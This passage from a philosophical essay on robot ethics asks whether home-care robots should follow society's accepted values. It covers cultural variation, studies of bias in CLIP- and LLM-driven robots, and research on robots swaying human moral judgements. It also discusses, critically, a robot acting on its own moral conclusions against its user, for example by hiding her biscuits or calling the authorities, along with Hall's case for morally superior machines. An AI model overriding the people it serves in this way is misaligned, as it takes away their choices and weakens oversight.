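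The minority fares even worse when people answer strategically. The majority can exaggerate its views to cancel out the minority's, and Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever each side settles on a single best answer, the majority wins every dispute. Their model has only two groups, with no disagreement inside either. They discuss avoiding these problems by picking one person at random and doing what she wants. Nobody would gain by lying, and a group making up a tenth of the people would get its way a tenth of the time. But few families would want a home robot that knocked before entering on nine days out of ten and came in without knocking on the other. Feffer and colleagues prefer that the groups talk to each other until they reach something everyone can accept.

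### Roboticists and Japan's robot culture

Roboticists sometimes help to create the attitudes they later cite, whereas polling a country about its values assumes that those values already exist. Japan is the usual example. In *Roboethics Roadmap* (2006), Veruggio writes that European literature is full of rebellious automata, while in Japanese mythology machines are always helpful and friendly. A company that believes this might conclude that Japanese society wants humanoid carers.

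In February 2004, participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a World Robot Declaration, which Veruggio quotes in his Barcelona abstract. They predicted that robots would be "partners that coexist with human beings", and called for the "promotion of public acceptability of robots" and for public organisations to introduce them. They would have had little reason to promote acceptance if they had thought the Japanese public already loved robots. The human-robot interaction researcher Selma Šabanović has argued that roboticists helped to make Japan's "robot culture". If so, support for care robots in a Japanese poll would partly reflect the influence of the people who want to build them.

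Differences between countries in survey answers may have causes other than national character. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports a survey in the United Kingdom and Japan in which British respondents tended to favour saving the most lives, while Japanese respondents had a much stronger preference for protecting pedestrians. The researchers suggest that this may reflect communitarian values, recent news about accidents involving elderly drivers, or the fact that fewer people in Japan own cars. The last two explanations have little to do with deep cultural values, so a designer who used this result to build "Japanese values" into a car might be building in a reaction to recent news.

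### Starting from relationships

Cultures sometimes differ on what a designer should ask about. Privacy and independence, the values that come up most often in the old woman's flat, belong to an individual. In two traditions that philosophers have brought into robot ethics, relationships are more basic.

In Confucian ethics, people's duties depend largely on their roles, such as parent, child or friend, and rites (shared forms of respectful behaviour) help people to become good. Care for ageing parents is among a child's most important duties. A designer who thought this way about a care robot for an old woman would consider how it affects her daughter as well as her. The designer might accept a robot that lifts the mother, because it leaves the daughter more energy for conversation, but worry about one that sends such reassuring pictures that the daughter stops visiting. The designer would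 also take the robot's greeting more seriously than most engineers do because, on this view, polite forms train the people who take part in them. A household that gets used to barking orders at a machine may lose some of that training.

Ubuntu is an ethical idea from southern Africa, often summed up as "a person is a person through other people." A designer who started from it would judge the robot by whether it strengthens the old woman's ties to the people around her. When she falls, the robot might call the neighbour before a company's remote operator. The neighbourhood might own one robot and decide together who may see its pictures, an arrangement that would probably alarm a European privacy lawyer.

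Both approaches have trouble accommodating a woman who wants to be left alone. If her family or neighbours treat her badly, a robot that strengthens those relationships may make her life worse, and a right to privacy would protect her better. Defenders can reply that neither tradition recommends bad relationships, but then they need a way to tell when a relationship is bad.

Neither tradition represents the opinion of a whole region. Many people in China don't reason as Confucians, and many in South Africa disagree about Ubuntu. Ubuntu's defenders usually make claims about people everywhere. They are arguing about which values are justified, and a poll can't settle that because it measures only which values people accept.

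### Universal principles

One reply to Veruggio's objection is to build robots around principles that the whole world shares. His roadmap refers to principles "adopted by most nations, Cultures and People of the World". It lists the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, United Nations conventions against racial discrimination and discrimination against women, UNESCO's declaration on bioethics, an international convention on indigenous peoples, and many others.

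The list is less universal than its title suggests, because much of it is European, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, directives on data protection and laboratory animals, and a regulation on the labelling of genetically modified organisms. These bind EU member states, which are mostly rich. Even the Universal Declaration dates from a time when much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule, though many former colonies have accepted human-rights treaties since independence.

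Agreement on a word can also hide disagreement about what it means. Privacy is one of the 13 principles that Veruggio wants roboticists to follow, but it is also on his list of issues that people define and apply differently across cultures, religions and societies. Everyone might agree that the home-care robot must respect the woman's privacy. But in one family, a daughter who sees pictures of her mother's bedroom is intruding, while in another, the two have always shared that room.

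In 2005 Veruggio wrote that the coming workshop should survey the ethical paradigms of different cultures and faiths and produce a "Rosetta Stone" of guidelines adjusted to each. The workshop's roadmap has a chapter on intercultural dialogue, but most of that chapter is a directory of organisations, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists.

Universal principles also conflict with what people accept. A German ethics commission decided in 2017 that a car facing an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by age or other personal features. Most of the Moral Machine's players wanted the car to make such distinctions. An engineer who follows the commission may well be right, but she can't say she is following society's values. She needs an argument that equal treatment is justified, and the number of signatures on a treaty is at most part of that argument.

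### Local adaptation

Another reply is to let the robot's values change from place to place. Pölzler imagines a car that follows the moral beliefs of the majority wherever it is driving. It would give less weight to saving the young after crossing from Russia into China, because Russia is in the Moral Machine's Western cluster and China is in the Eastern one. The beliefs in the country where engineers designed the car would not affect it.

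Pölzler sees several advantages in this approach. People may accept such a car sooner, and all cars in the same place would behave consistently, which would make accidents less deadly. The approach would also avoid what he calls moral colonialism, in which manufacturers in a few countries such as the United States, Germany and Japan export their moral views along with their cars.

It is hard to define a society. Pölzler points out that the term could mean one of the Moral Machine's huge clusters or somewhere as small as Bavaria, and that the engineer also has to decide how large a majority must be and whether gut reactions count or only considered beliefs. For the home-care robot, even Bavaria may be too big. The old woman may have grown up in Anatolia, her daughter may watch its camera images from Seoul, and a Polish carer may come in the mornings. What happens in the bedroom affects all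 three, so a geographical border can't settle whose values count.

Adaptation also needs limits. Pölzler considers a society in which most people want cars always to favour white people or men. He finds it most plausible that some broad rules, grounded in human nature and the human condition, hold everywhere and forbid this. That is sensible, but it reintroduces universal principles and the question of who writes them. He also reports that Udo Di Fabio, a former German constitutional judge, fears China might program cars to spare people with high social-credit scores. Such cars would follow the government's values, which may not be the majority's.

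### User choice

If societies are so hard to define, the robot could follow the values of the person it serves. *What should AI see?* reports that an expert group of the European Commission recommended that developers of driverless vehicles let users choose and offer forms of consent that go beyond "take-it-or-leave-it". This works better for a home robot than for a car, since most of what the robot does affects a few people who know each other. If the old woman doesn't want to be filmed, the opinion of 65 per cent of a sample hardly matters.

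But a user can choose only among the options the designers thought of. A settings menu might offer the old woman three levels of video quality but no way to make the robot ask her sister first. Her choice can also affect others, such as a carer who never saw the menu and doesn't want to be recorded.

User choice isn't neutral between cultures either, because it rests on the view that an individual should decide about her own care. In some families, the children expect to decide together with their mother, or she expects them to decide for her and would find the robot's questions embarrassing. The designer could let her hand the decision over to her family, but then the robot would need a way to tell whether she did so freely. Always requiring her personal consent protects her from pressure, but it also favors one view of how families should work.

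### Asking people whom designers leave out

The remaining reply is to bring more people into the design. Unlike poll respondents, they can object to the questions as well as answer them. For *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) held workshops on robots that coach people in mental wellbeing. The 22 participants were six visitors to a science festival, 12 people at a conference for women in computer science, and four academics with an interest in the history and philosophy of science. The festival visitors tried a short exercise with one of two small robots, and the others watched a video of one. All participants then wrote comments on a worksheet about ethical issues and discussed them.

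Several participants raised Veruggio's objection in their own words. One feared that the robot would treat all its users "as white western users" and give inappropriate advice to users who are not. Axelsson and colleagues attribute this remark to an academic in their main text but to a conference participant in their table of quotations. Another participant asked why robots are always white. A third wrote that a robot's conversation has to be relevant to everyone, because otherwise "it can only talk about yoga and green juice".

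The participants also changed what the researchers asked. The worksheet covered six issues, including physical safety, data security and equality across users, but not the robot's place in an organisation. Participants pointed out this omission, which a survey about whether employees like the robot's voice would not have revealed. The academics said they wouldn't use such a robot if their employer could see the data, and they worried about having to "perform a type of wellness" at work. In response, the researchers made ownership of the robot and its data one of their four main questions. The others were whether the robot is safe, who it is for and who helped to build it, and why anyone should use a robot at all.

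It is less clear whom these 22 people represent. Axelsson and colleagues fairly describe their groups as under-represented in robotics, but they recruited everyone at events at the University of Cambridge, and at least seven participants had already finished a graduate degree or a doctorate. At the conference, nine people reported a background in computer science and two often worked with social robots. The participants came from several continents, including people from China, India and Brazil, but a computer scientist at Cambridge can't speak for a farm worker in India or a retired miner in Britain just because they share a nationality. Nobody who gave an age was over 65, so a company that relied on this study for the home-care robot would have no views from anyone known to be as old as its customer. The researchers didn't collect ages at the festival, to protect the visitors' privacy.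 They suggest that later studies work with communities in particular places.

Participation also doesn't determine who decides when participants disagree. One festival visitor, an engineer, thought that a robot's cuteness should be a background concern, while two others said that it helped them relate to the robot. The researchers treat this as a reason not to leave design to engineers, but someone still has to choose the robot's face. A company can also consult the old woman and then build the robot it had already planned. To prevent that, participants would need some power over the result, such as a vote on whether the robot goes on sale with its camera switched on.

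Axelsson and colleagues mention citizens' assemblies as a possible method. Organisers choose a representative group by lottery, and the group discusses a question and helps decide it. This would reach people who never visit science festivals. But the organisers would first have to decide whether to draw from one city, the whole country, or all the countries where the company hopes to sell the robot.

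## Can a robot follow accepted values and still act wrongly?

A robot can follow accepted values perfectly and still act wrongly, because a society can accept something that is wrong. This holds even if the designer consulted the right people and counted all their views fairly. It doesn't follow that engineers should give robots a morality of their own. Defenders of the conformity position have good replies to that proposal, but weaker ones to the more modest idea that a robot should not take part in some accepted practices.

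### The argument from moral error

The argument has four steps:

1. Past societies accepted serious wrongs, such as slavery and laws that kept women from voting or owning property.
2. Most people in those societies saw nothing wrong with their values, and people today have no obvious reason to think they are better at noticing their own mistakes. So society probably accepts some serious wrongs now.
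3. A robot that follows accepted values will follow the mistaken ones too, whenever its work involves them.
4. It will therefore sometimes do wrong while working exactly as its designers intended.

Suppose a company had sold a home-care robot to an old woman in Mississippi in 1960 and taught it the local manners. When a Black friend came to visit her, the robot would have sent him to the back door. Most of her white neighbours would have called this good behaviour.

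The first step holds only if accepted values can differ from justified ones. Moral relativists deny that they can, because they think the majority's beliefs determine what is right. In *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, the philosopher James Rachels (1999) points out that, on this view, a South African who wondered in 1975 whether apartheid was right would only have had to check whether it conformed to his society's moral code. The example is slightly oversimplified, since most South Africans were Black people whom the policy oppressed, and the result would have depended on whose approval counted. But a white resident who asked only his neighbours would probably have heard that apartheid was right.

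Rachels explains that the same view lets a relativist accept reformers who complain that society isn't living up to its own ideals, but makes anyone who challenges the ideals themselves wrong by definition. A woman who demanded the vote where nearly everybody thought politics unsuitable for women would have been mistaken until she persuaded a majority, and right from then on, although her arguments were the same.

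A care robot might work in a country where nearly everyone accepts that a daughter decides for her mother once the mother is over eighty. If the robot's only standard is what people there accept, and the mother tells it that she can decide for herself when to go to bed, it would treat her complaint as a mistake and turn off the light.

However, a designer can choose conformity without being a relativist. She may believe that society is sometimes wrong but that its values are still her safest guide. She can accept all four steps and ask what guide would be better.

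She would also be right that the argument doesn't identify the mistakes. Suppose her robot follows 100 norms, and each has a 99 per cent chance of being justified. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 are justified is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the robot probably has at least one unjustified norm. In reality the errors would tend to cluster, because one false belief about a group of people can undermine many norms. But the calculation would be the same for 100 norms she had invented herself.

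Society is also unlikely to be wrong about everything. Rachels argues that no group could survive if it didn't care for its young, and that no complex society could last if people had no reason to expect the truth from each other or were free to kill. This gives the designer some reason to trust her robot's norms against lying and injury. But slave-owning societies had such norms too, and didn't apply them to everybody.

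That pattern may help to find present mistakes. Hall (2000), in *Ethics for Machines*, observes that almost all the moral progress of the previous four decades lay in extending to others the consideration people already gave their neighbours. So an engineer could look for people whom an accepted norm protects less than others. When a robot cares for an old woman at home, she may be one of them. Few people object when a nurse discusses a ninety-year-old patient with the patient's daughter as though the patient weren't in the room, and a robot that learned its manners from such visits would do the same.

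### Prejudice from training data

Robots can also pick up wrongs that society officially rejects. Many depend on AI models whose training data contain a great deal of prejudice.

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, demonstrated this in simulation. They tested a published method for controlling a robot arm. The method used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions and was trained on data from the internet. In each trial, two blocks lay on a table, each covered with photographs of one person's face. The people in the photographs had stated their own sex and ethnicity. The robot received a command such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box" and could take up to three actions. The team tested 62 commands in about 1.3 million trials.

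Across all commands, the robot packed men's faces in about 50 per cent of runs and women's in about 40 per cent. The widest gap, between Asian men and Black women, was nearly 12 percentage points. The robot chose Black men's faces about 10 per cent more often when the command asked for a "criminal" than when it asked for a "person", and Latino men's faces about 10 per cent more often for a "janitor". It was less likely to choose women of any ethnicity for "doctor", and more likely to choose Black and Latina women for "homemaker".

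A passport-style photograph doesn't show whether somebody is a doctor or a criminal, so Hundt and colleagues suggest the robot should have refused such commands. It left both blocks alone in only a third of the trials. The team notes that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would have scored 100 per cent, although it would also be unable to do useful tasks such as fetching a glass of water.

"Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes" counts any statistically significant difference between groups as a malignant stereotype. That definition is too broad, because with 1.3 million trials even a gap of half a percentage point can be significant. Some of the overall gap may also arise only because CLIP recognises certain faces less well, which is unfair to those people but isn't a stereotype about them. The changes in results between the "person" and "criminal" commands are harder to dismiss.

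In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) moved from pictures to language models and to tasks closer to home care. They described a situation to the model in a sentence or two, inserted a word for a person, and calculated the probability the model assigned to each possible continuation. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the smaller Mistral 7B, both now old.

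| The robot has to choose | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| which of six emotions to show | sadness for "Palestinian", "blind", "mute", "paralyzed" and "amputee" | disgust for "Iraqi", "Christian", "Muslim" and "Jewish"; fear for "Arab"; sadness for "paralyzed", "old" and "elderly" |
| whose office it expects to be dirty | "gypsy", "ADHD", "child", "teenager" and "young" | only "Black" passed 50 per cent |
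| whom to trust little as a workmate | "gypsy", "blind", "mute" and "paralyzed" | many groups, including "Black" and "Nigerian", but also "American" and "man" |

A home-care robot controlled by Mistral 7B would look sad whenever it met somebody its records called "elderly", but happy or surprised if the records said "older adult". GPT-3.5 linked the word "gypsy" with dirt, but didn't do so for "Romani", a word for the same people. A company could therefore remove some of these results by changing the words it uses, but that wouldn't guarantee that the prejudice had gone.

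The models also had to decide whom to ask for help. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured non-disabled people as cooks, including over people whose disability has no bearing on cooking, and it asked women more often than men to do the laundry. Azeem and colleagues write that the model also preferred to ask women and non-binary people to serve coffee, but their figures show a slight preference for men over women, and for both over non-binary people.

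These tests probably overstate what a real robot would do. The researchers deliberately inserted personal characteristics irrelevant to the task, and the models had to pick from a list with no "I can't tell" option. Some of the outputs the team counts as harmful are also debatable. Keeping a larger distance from an autistic person might insult him or might be what he wants, and the robot could ask. As rescue robots, both models tended to give low priority to white and able-bodied people, so they did not simply repeat society's prejudices.

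Later models have not clearly solved the problem, though the evidence from robots is thin. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or o1 chose which member of an office's personnel staff a robot should go to. Over 100 runs, the models consistently sent it to the same employee, Mary, who ended up with an unfair share of the work. The suggested explanation, which is a guess, is that she seemed more experienced, an impression connected with her age, gender and cultural background. If she was more experienced, choosing her once was sensible, and the unfairness came from choosing her every time.

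Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, isolated the effect of a face more carefully. They made 480 pictures from real photographs, changing only the face, to represent ten demographic groups in six occupations. Five current models then chose between two people, guessed their social position or recommended a salary. Differences between groups remained, but their size depended heavily on the task. The experiment didn't involve robots, but a home-care robot with such a model would use it to interpret images of the old woman's visitors.

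A defender of conformity can fairly say that all these systems fail to conform, so the studies don't prove that society's declared values are mistaken. Most people would be appalled by a robot that looked disgusted at a Jewish visitor, and many countries prohibit direct discrimination, meaning worse treatment because of a characteristic such as sex or disability. But the studies do show that "accepted values" can mean either what people say they approve of or what they habitually write and do. An engineer who uses a ready-made AI model in her robot gets a mixture of both.

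She may also assume that somebody else has checked it. Azeem and colleagues cite research by Widder and Nafus in which the people who made AI models and those who built applications each left fairness to the other.

### When the popular choice is the problem

Some questionable practices are popular even after people have thought about them. *Gender and Robots* (2022), a review of earlier research, describes a study in which 84 men and 79 women preferred a healthcare robot when it appeared female. A company that asked its customers would therefore probably give the home-care robot a woman's voice. This would please the customers and break no law or social convention, but each robot would slightly reinforce the idea that looking after people is women's work.

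The review recommends that roboticists resist using gender norms this way, even if the norms help a robot get on with people in the short term. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) extends the concern to a humanoid's skin tone, face and body, which can also suggest who serves and who gives orders.

This is a better example of possible moral error than the packing robot, because the customers openly endorse what they are choosing. It is still disputed, because a study of preferences can't show that female-sounding robots change what anybody believes about women, and one more of them in a kitchen may change very little. If the old woman relaxes with a female voice, denying her one would also take away some of her comfort for the sake of other women. The company could let her choose any voice without preselecting a female one.

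A robot could depart further from convention by objecting to what people say. Azeem and colleagues mention a proposal by Winkle and colleagues to apply feminist principles to human-robot interaction, with more attention to power and individual values. Suppose the old woman's nephew tells the robot that it belongs in the kitchen, like all women. Domestic staff have traditionally had to smile at such remarks. The robot could laugh, say nothing, or reply that it won't joke about women that way.

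The reply is less radical than it seems, because the nephew's society probably claims to believe in equality. The robot would be using the society's own ideals to challenge one of its habits, as Rachels' acceptable reformer does. The nephew would also remain free to argue, apologise or repeat the joke. A company would still need to find out how the old woman feels about the reply, since she might be glad of the support or mortified that a machine had scolded her guest.

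### Hall's case for morally better machines

In the passage that Veruggio quoted in 2005, J. Storrs Hall drew a much bolder conclusion from human fallibility: if people can build machines with a better moral sense than their own, they have a duty to do so. He called it "the height of arrogance to assume that we are the final word in goodness" and argued that such machines would take better care of everything people value.

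The rest of his essay is more cautious than this ending. Hall compares moral codes to languages. People are born with a capacity to learn one, and the codes change and compete over generations. A code that makes people act against their immediate interests can help their society prosper, even if nobody understands why. In that sense, he writes, "the codes are smarter than the people are". When people start to revise their code, they first adjust it to suit their self-interest, usually with poor results.

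This supports the conformist's point that conventions can contain knowledge an engineer lacks. The engineer should also be suspicious of an apparent mistake in society's values if correcting it would help her company sell more robots.

Hall judges a moral code largely by whether it makes a society fit and dynamic, but societies have also grown rich and powerful through slavery. Voss, in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, objects that Hall never justifies treating fitness and dynamism as the goal, and that he confuses describing morality with prescribing it. A robot would need to know more than which codes spread to determine which ones it ought to follow.

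People would also find it hard to recognise a morally better machine. If a home-care robot disagreed with everyone about how to treat the old woman, it might have noticed something they had missed, or it might be broken. They could test it only with the values whose reliability is in doubt. Sometimes they could check its reasons, for example that her family had stopped asking her opinion. But if nobody could follow its reasons, they would have to take its judgement on trust.

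In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter from a later book, Hall hopes that AI will be free of humanity's animal heritage and blind spots. The experiments with CLIP and the language models count against this. A machine has no animal ancestors, but it can still inherit people's blind spots if it learns from what they have written.

### Do engineers have a mandate to improve society?

Engineers have no mandate to reform society, which justifies conforming to accepted values better than it justifies indifference. An engineer who wants society to treat women or old people differently can vote, write articles and join a campaign like everybody else. Building her views into thousands of robots would give her an advantage over her opponents.

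Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, fears that intelligent machines could reverse a gradual movement towards human equality, and he wants a broad political movement to regulate their motives. Voters can be wrong, as the history of slavery and segregation shows, but they decide in public, and opponents can try to persuade them to reverse the decision. If an engineer made the decision in a robot's settings, few people would even know about it.

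However, the engineer doesn't need an electoral mandate to refuse to help with a wrong, such as programming a robot to send Black visitors to the back door. The old woman is entitled to decide her own bedtime, meals and voice settings, but not whether a robot humiliates her guests. So the engineer can leave a custom alone if it affects only the person who chooses it, but needs much more reason to automate one that harms somebody else.

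Some cases will fall in between, such as keeping hens in small cages, which many people believe is a serious wrong though most societies still accept it. If the home-care robot does the shopping, it could buy whatever eggs the woman asks for, suggest others, or refuse. The hens can't consent, so the choice isn't only her business. But reasonable people still disagree about it, and she needs food. An engineer who made the robot refuse would be using her dependence on it to win a public argument. It would be easier to defend a robot that suggested other eggs and let her turn the suggestions off.

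### Is a robot with its own morality too dangerous?

A robot that acts on its own moral conclusions can also be dangerous. It might decide that biscuits are bad for the old woman and hide them, or that her daughter neglects her and call the authorities. Hiding the biscuits is paternalistic, since it overrides her choice for her own good. Calling the authorities could be right, but if the robot has misunderstood a quarrel, the call could break up the family.

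In a 2015 blog post, Nell Watson went further and called a morally righteous machine far more dangerous than an amoral one. A sociopath usually acts alone, she argued, but many machines with the same convictions could join in a crusade. She was speculating about machines much more capable than a care robot, but a lesser form of the risk already applies to any product sold in large numbers. One human carer's mistaken idea about biscuits affects only her own clients, while a mistaken rule in a software update reaches every home at once.

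This is a good reason not to build the kind of machine Hall wanted, at least until people have a reliable way to check its judgement. It doesn't support following every accepted value, because mistaken values spread through a software update just as fast. A robot can also depart from custom without reasoning about morality for itself. "Open the front door to every visitor" is a fixed rule the family can read, and a robot that follows it is at least as predictable as one that sorts visitors by colour.

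### Do law and rights correct custom well enough?

A defender of conformity can add that modern societies correct their own customs through courts, constitutions and rights, which are accepted values too. A robot that followed the law against discrimination would avoid most of what Azeem and colleagues found, whatever prejudices the people around it had. In this version of the conformity position, the robot follows a society's considered rules and ideals over its habits.

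This is an improvement, and it also helps reformers. Martin Luther King could use his country's founding promise of equality to criticize its treatment of Black Americans. A robot that followed that promise might have opened the front door to Black visitors in 1960.

But the law of Mississippi required much of the segregation that the robot's manners would have reflected, and South African law required apartheid. When legislators share the mistake, obeying the law makes it worse. The law also doesn't cover most of daily life. For example, no statute prevents a robot from talking over an old woman's head. Hall makes a similar point about corporations, noting that people would harshly judge a person whose only moral standard was obeying the law.

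The appeal to law and rights works against ordinary prejudice in a country with decent laws, but it doesn't show that following accepted values is always right, because laws and ideals can also be mistaken.

### What a robot could follow instead

An engineer who rejects existing preferences as the final standard could aim for what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them, instead of substituting her own preferences. Someone who wants the robot to report every fall to her daughter might change her mind if she learned that the company keeps the reports. This standard corrects mistakes that come from ignorance, but the engineer would often have to guess what people would want, and people may keep some prejudices even after a lot of thought.

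A roboticist could also aim to serve people's interests, meaning what is good for them whether or not they want it. The robot would then remind an old woman to take her tablets even if she found this annoying. If the roboticist took this aim further, the robot would also hide her biscuits to stop her from eating too many.

Rights, by contrast, limit what a robot may do to anybody, however many people approve. A right to equal treatment would have kept the front door open. Few rights bear on how to lay a table or how long to wait after knocking, so the robot could follow local convention within these limits. The engineer would still need to justify her list of rights, as she would with universal principles.

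The philosopher John Rawls suggested a way to look for such reasons. People should choose the rules of their society as if they didn't know which place in it they would occupy. Someone who might turn out to be the mother, the daughter or the paid carer has less temptation to favour one of them. But people can apply this test in different ways, as invented scores for two policies show:

| Policy | Mother | Daughter | Carer | Average | Lowest |
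| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the daughter everything | 2 | 9 | 5 | 5.3 | 2 |
| Ask the mother first | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

According to Hall, Rawls would choose the policy whose worst position is best, so the robot would ask the mother first. Hall considers this a logical error. Rawls's rule would make sense if an enemy were going to assign the positions, but each person is equally likely to get any of them, so Hall would compare the averages. The robot would then tell the daughter everything.

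The scores also depend on whom the engineer asks. If they ask only the daughter how much her mother minds, the 2 might become a 7, and both methods would favour telling the daughter everything.

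## What if robots change the values they were built to follow?

A robot can probably help change the values it was built to follow. This is a problem for the conformity position, which treats a society's values as a fixed target. In experiments, robots have swayed children's answers and adults' moral judgements within a single short session. These experiments are weak evidence of how years of living with robots would affect a society, but designers can still prepare for the possibility that its values will shift.

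Suppose a manufacturer asks the public in 2026 whether a home-care robot may film an old woman's bedroom all night, and 70 per cent object. It sells the robot with the camera off at night but lets families switch it on. Many do, nothing terrible happens, and by 2036 only 30 per cent object. A manufacturer that follows accepted values would then leave the camera on by default, even though its own robots helped to change those values.

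The poll would look the same whether people had changed their minds because the camera turned out to prevent deaths or had just stopped noticing it.

### How technology changes morality

Technomoral change occurs when technology changes people's moral beliefs or practices, whether or not the new ones are justified. Philosophers of technology have described at least six ways this happens, and a home-care robot could be involved in all of them.

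Technology gives people new options, which raise new moral questions. Once mechanical ventilators could keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, doctors had to decide whether it was right to take organs from such a patient. A daughter who can check on her mother at any hour faces a smaller question of this kind, because others can now ask why she didn't.

Technology also changes the risks of an action. By some estimates, effective contraception cut the yearly risk of an unwanted pregnancy from over 85 per cent to under 5 per cent, and sex before marriage lost much of its stigma. If a robot brings a mother her tablets and reports that all is well, her daughter can skip a Sunday visit without much risk to her mother. If enough families skip visits often enough, visiting a parent may come to seem optional.

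The robot may change relationships by becoming a kind of companion, and the family will have to decide whether a child may shout at it. It can also change what people expect of each other. Washing machines saved work, but some researchers think they also raised the standard of cleanliness, so women washed more often. Relatives might similarly expect the daughter to answer every alert from the robot within minutes. The robot can also shift the balance of power, because its recordings would let the daughter check when a paid carer arrived and left, while the carer might have no access to them.

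Finally, technology changes how people see a situation. Ultrasound pictures led some parents to see a foetus as a possible patient. The daughter might come to see old age mainly as a set of risks if she receives a daily chart of her mother's steps, sleep and stumbles. After some years, she could see constant monitoring as ordinary care and a closed bedroom door as negligence.

*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) argues that moral concepts, such as "brain death" and "reproductive autonomy", also help determine what effect a new technology has. A family that calls the robot's pictures "check-ins" will probably object to them less than one that calls them "surveillance".

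None of these effects is certain, and some could go the other way. A daughter who no longer has to lift her mother may enjoy the visits more and come more often.

### Children and three small robots

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) is the clearest demonstration that robots can exert social pressure. It adapts an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which participants look at a line and say which of three others has the same length. The correct answer is obvious, but each participant answers last, after several people who are secretly working for the experimenter. In 12 of the 18 rounds, these people all give the same wrong answer.

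Sixty adults did the task alone, with three people or with three Nao robots, humanoids 58 centimetres tall. The human group made participants less accurate in the 12 misleading rounds, and 83 per cent of their wrong answers matched the group's. The robots had no detectable effect on adults. An earlier study by Brandstetter and colleagues, with four Nao robots, also found that adults followed people but not robots.

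Then 43 children aged seven to nine did the task, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The children with robots were less accurate in the misleading rounds but not in the other six, so the novelty of the robots hadn't simply distracted them. In the misleading rounds, 74 per cent of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

The published test statistics imply that the children gave 65 wrong answers out of 264 (22 × 12), and that 48 of these matched the robots' answer. The other 17 were for the remaining wrong line. If ordinary mistakes were split evenly between the two wrong lines, they would also account for about 17 of the 48 matching answers. That leaves roughly 31 answers, or 12 per cent of the total, in which a child followed the robots. The effect was real, but the children still answered correctly about three times in four.

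Vollmer and colleagues didn't test how children respond to wrong answers from other children, so they can't say whether robots are more or less persuasive than classmates. The children may also have deferred to the adult who brought the robots. The researchers reply that robots usually belong to somebody and could pass on that person's influence. This is a fair point about a robot that a company supplies and updates.

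The experiment was about the length of lines. A child who repeats a wrong answer to fit in may not believe it, and even if the child does, their views about what is right may not have changed.

### A question about knocking over a computer

Tom Williams and Ryan Blake Jackson, of the Colorado School of Mines, studied moral judgements directly and noticed a flaw in how robots handle ambiguous commands. If somebody says "bring me the cup" and there are two cups, the robot asks which one. The software typically asks this as soon as it detects the ambiguity, before checking whether the command is morally acceptable. A robot that would refuse to hurt anybody might therefore respond to an order to punch Sean by asking which Sean, which makes it appear willing to do it.

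In Jackson and Williams's *Robot* (2018), 60 Americans recruited online imagined a robot in front of two important laboratory computers and rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one. Some then read that they had told the robot to destroy "the computer" and that it had asked whether they meant the left or the right one. The control group read a version in which the command was to inspect the computer. Everyone then gave a second rating, and ratings rose more among people who had read the command to destroy.

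The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. For people's own moral judgements it was about 107, and anything over 100 counts as decisive.

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, repeated the test with videos of a real robot and a milder offence, knocking a computer over. They analysed the answers of 58 people, who at first considered this clearly wrong. The ratings again rose more after the robot asked which computer to knock over. The difference was about one standard deviation (a measure of how much the individual changes varied), with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 1.6. The new data fitted the effect found in the text experiment about 2,100 times better than no effect.

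The researchers admit that the human's command could have caused the change on its own, since hearing a colleague calmly ask for a computer to be knocked over suggests there may be a good reason. Their next experiment, designed mainly to test better software, helps to address this possibility. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2022) showed 80 people a video in which a man tells a robot to steal "the cash box". Half saw the robot ask whether he meant the green or the red one, and half saw it say it could not steal either because stealing was forbidden. People who saw the refusal considered the theft less permissible, with a Bayes factor of 18.7.

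Everybody in that experiment heard the same command, so the robot's reply must have made the difference. But nobody rated the theft beforehand, so the difference may have arisen because the robot's refusal strengthened the norm against stealing, not because its question weakened it. Either way, the robot influenced a moral judgement. All three experiments come from the same laboratory, so a replication by other researchers would be more convincing.

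It is also unclear what changed. Some participants may have inferred that the computers were already broken, which would change their beliefs about the facts but not their norm against destroying property. Others may have taken the robot's apparent willingness as a sign that destroying property was acceptable in that office.

### From a laboratory to a society

These experiments measured people's answers minutes after a short exposure. For robots to change a society's values, the effect would have to last, affect what people do, and push many households in the same direction. Jackson and Williams say that they don't know whether the influence continues after people leave the room, and that they have only people's own reports of what they think.

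A short experiment can also underestimate an effect. The old woman's grandson might hear the robot's opinions every weekend for eight years, and millions of other children might hear them from the same software. But he also has parents, teachers and friends, who would notice and argue if he picked up something odd. An experiment with three robots in an empty classroom leaves out most of those influences.

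*Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, an article by Steffen Steinert and others, examines four past episodes in which a whole group's morality changed radically and technology played a noteworthy role. These cases make a similar role for robots more plausible, but laws, religion and economic change also contributed to past moral revolutions. Nobody could have predicted contraception's effect on marriage by giving a few dozen people a questionnaire about it.

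Following families for years would provide better evidence. A health service that planned to give robots to 400 old people could choose 200 by lot to receive them two years before the rest. Suppose the share of families objecting to night-time filming fell from 60 to 40 per cent among those with robots, and from 60 to 55 per cent among those still waiting. The robots would then probably account for about 15 of the 20 percentage points.

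### Drift and lock-in

Robots could affect a society's values in two opposite ways. One is drift, where robots change people's values without anyone deciding that they should. The other is lock-in, where robots keep old values in force after people would otherwise have given them up.

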